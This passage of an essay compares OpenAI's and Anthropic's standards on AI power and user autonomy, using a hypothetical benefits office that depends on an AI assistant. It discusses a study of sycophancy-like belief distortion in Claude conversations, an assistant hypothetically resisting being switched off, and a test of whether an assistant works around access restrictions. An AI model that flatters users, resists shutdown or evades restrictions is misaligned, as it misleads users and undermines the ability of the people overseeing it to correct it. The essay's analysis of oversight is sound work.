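In these documents, OpenAI mostly limits which goals a model may pursue, and expects an agent to stay within a scope that people have agreed. Anthropic also tries to describe a character that handles power well, including restraint and cooperation with people who want to take the power back. Rules about goals are probably easier to test. A description of character may give more guidance in unforeseen situations, but leaves more to the model's judgement.

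Both companies also want their models to protect users' ability to think for themselves. Anthropic's constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want a programming lesson, but someone who has said she wants to improve her skills should get help with that. This test works less well in the benefits office, where a new caseworker may be happy to let the assistant do the difficult part and her employer may like the speed. Claimants would object if their cases went wrong two years later and nobody left in the office could spot the mistake.

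The assistant in that office did nothing clearly wrong by the standards of either document. It did the work it was given, pursued no agenda and never resisted being switched off. The constitution warns that people might, perhaps by accident, give AI systems power that they cannot take back in practice. But the benefits office did this through a series of hiring decisions in which the assistant took no part.

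Most of the evidence on whether models follow their developers' written standards comes from the developers themselves. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues, several of whom worked at Anthropic, used automated tools to examine about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for signs that it might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a false belief or writing a personal message that the user sent unchanged. They found severe potential for distortion in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But users rated conversations with greater potential for distortion more favourably than others. Training on user ratings, which may already contribute to sycophancy, could therefore also work against a developer's written standards.

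The study covered consumers, not employees, and measured the potential for harm in a conversation rather than what people did afterwards. A low rate per conversation is also weak evidence about dependence, which can build up over thousands of conversations that are each acceptable.

### Taking influence back

Whether an office can take back influence from an assistant depends on its staff as well as the assistant. Suppose the benefits manager switches her assistant off and it complies at once. She regains control of the intake, but her staff can process only 150 of the 300 claims that arrive each week, so the queue will grow until she hires or trains more people. If the assistant had tried to stop her, she would have had a different problem, which more staff could not solve.

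An office could check whether the assistant accepts limits by restricting its access, in the live system or in a copy, and seeing whether it tries to work around the restriction. It could check whether staff can manage without the assistant by switching it off for a day. At 60 claims a day, the smaller team would fall about 30 behind, but from this modest backlog the office would learn how long a real failure would take to clear. The manager could also give each new caseworker some claims to assess unaided every week, although no study here shows how many would be enough to build or keep the skill.
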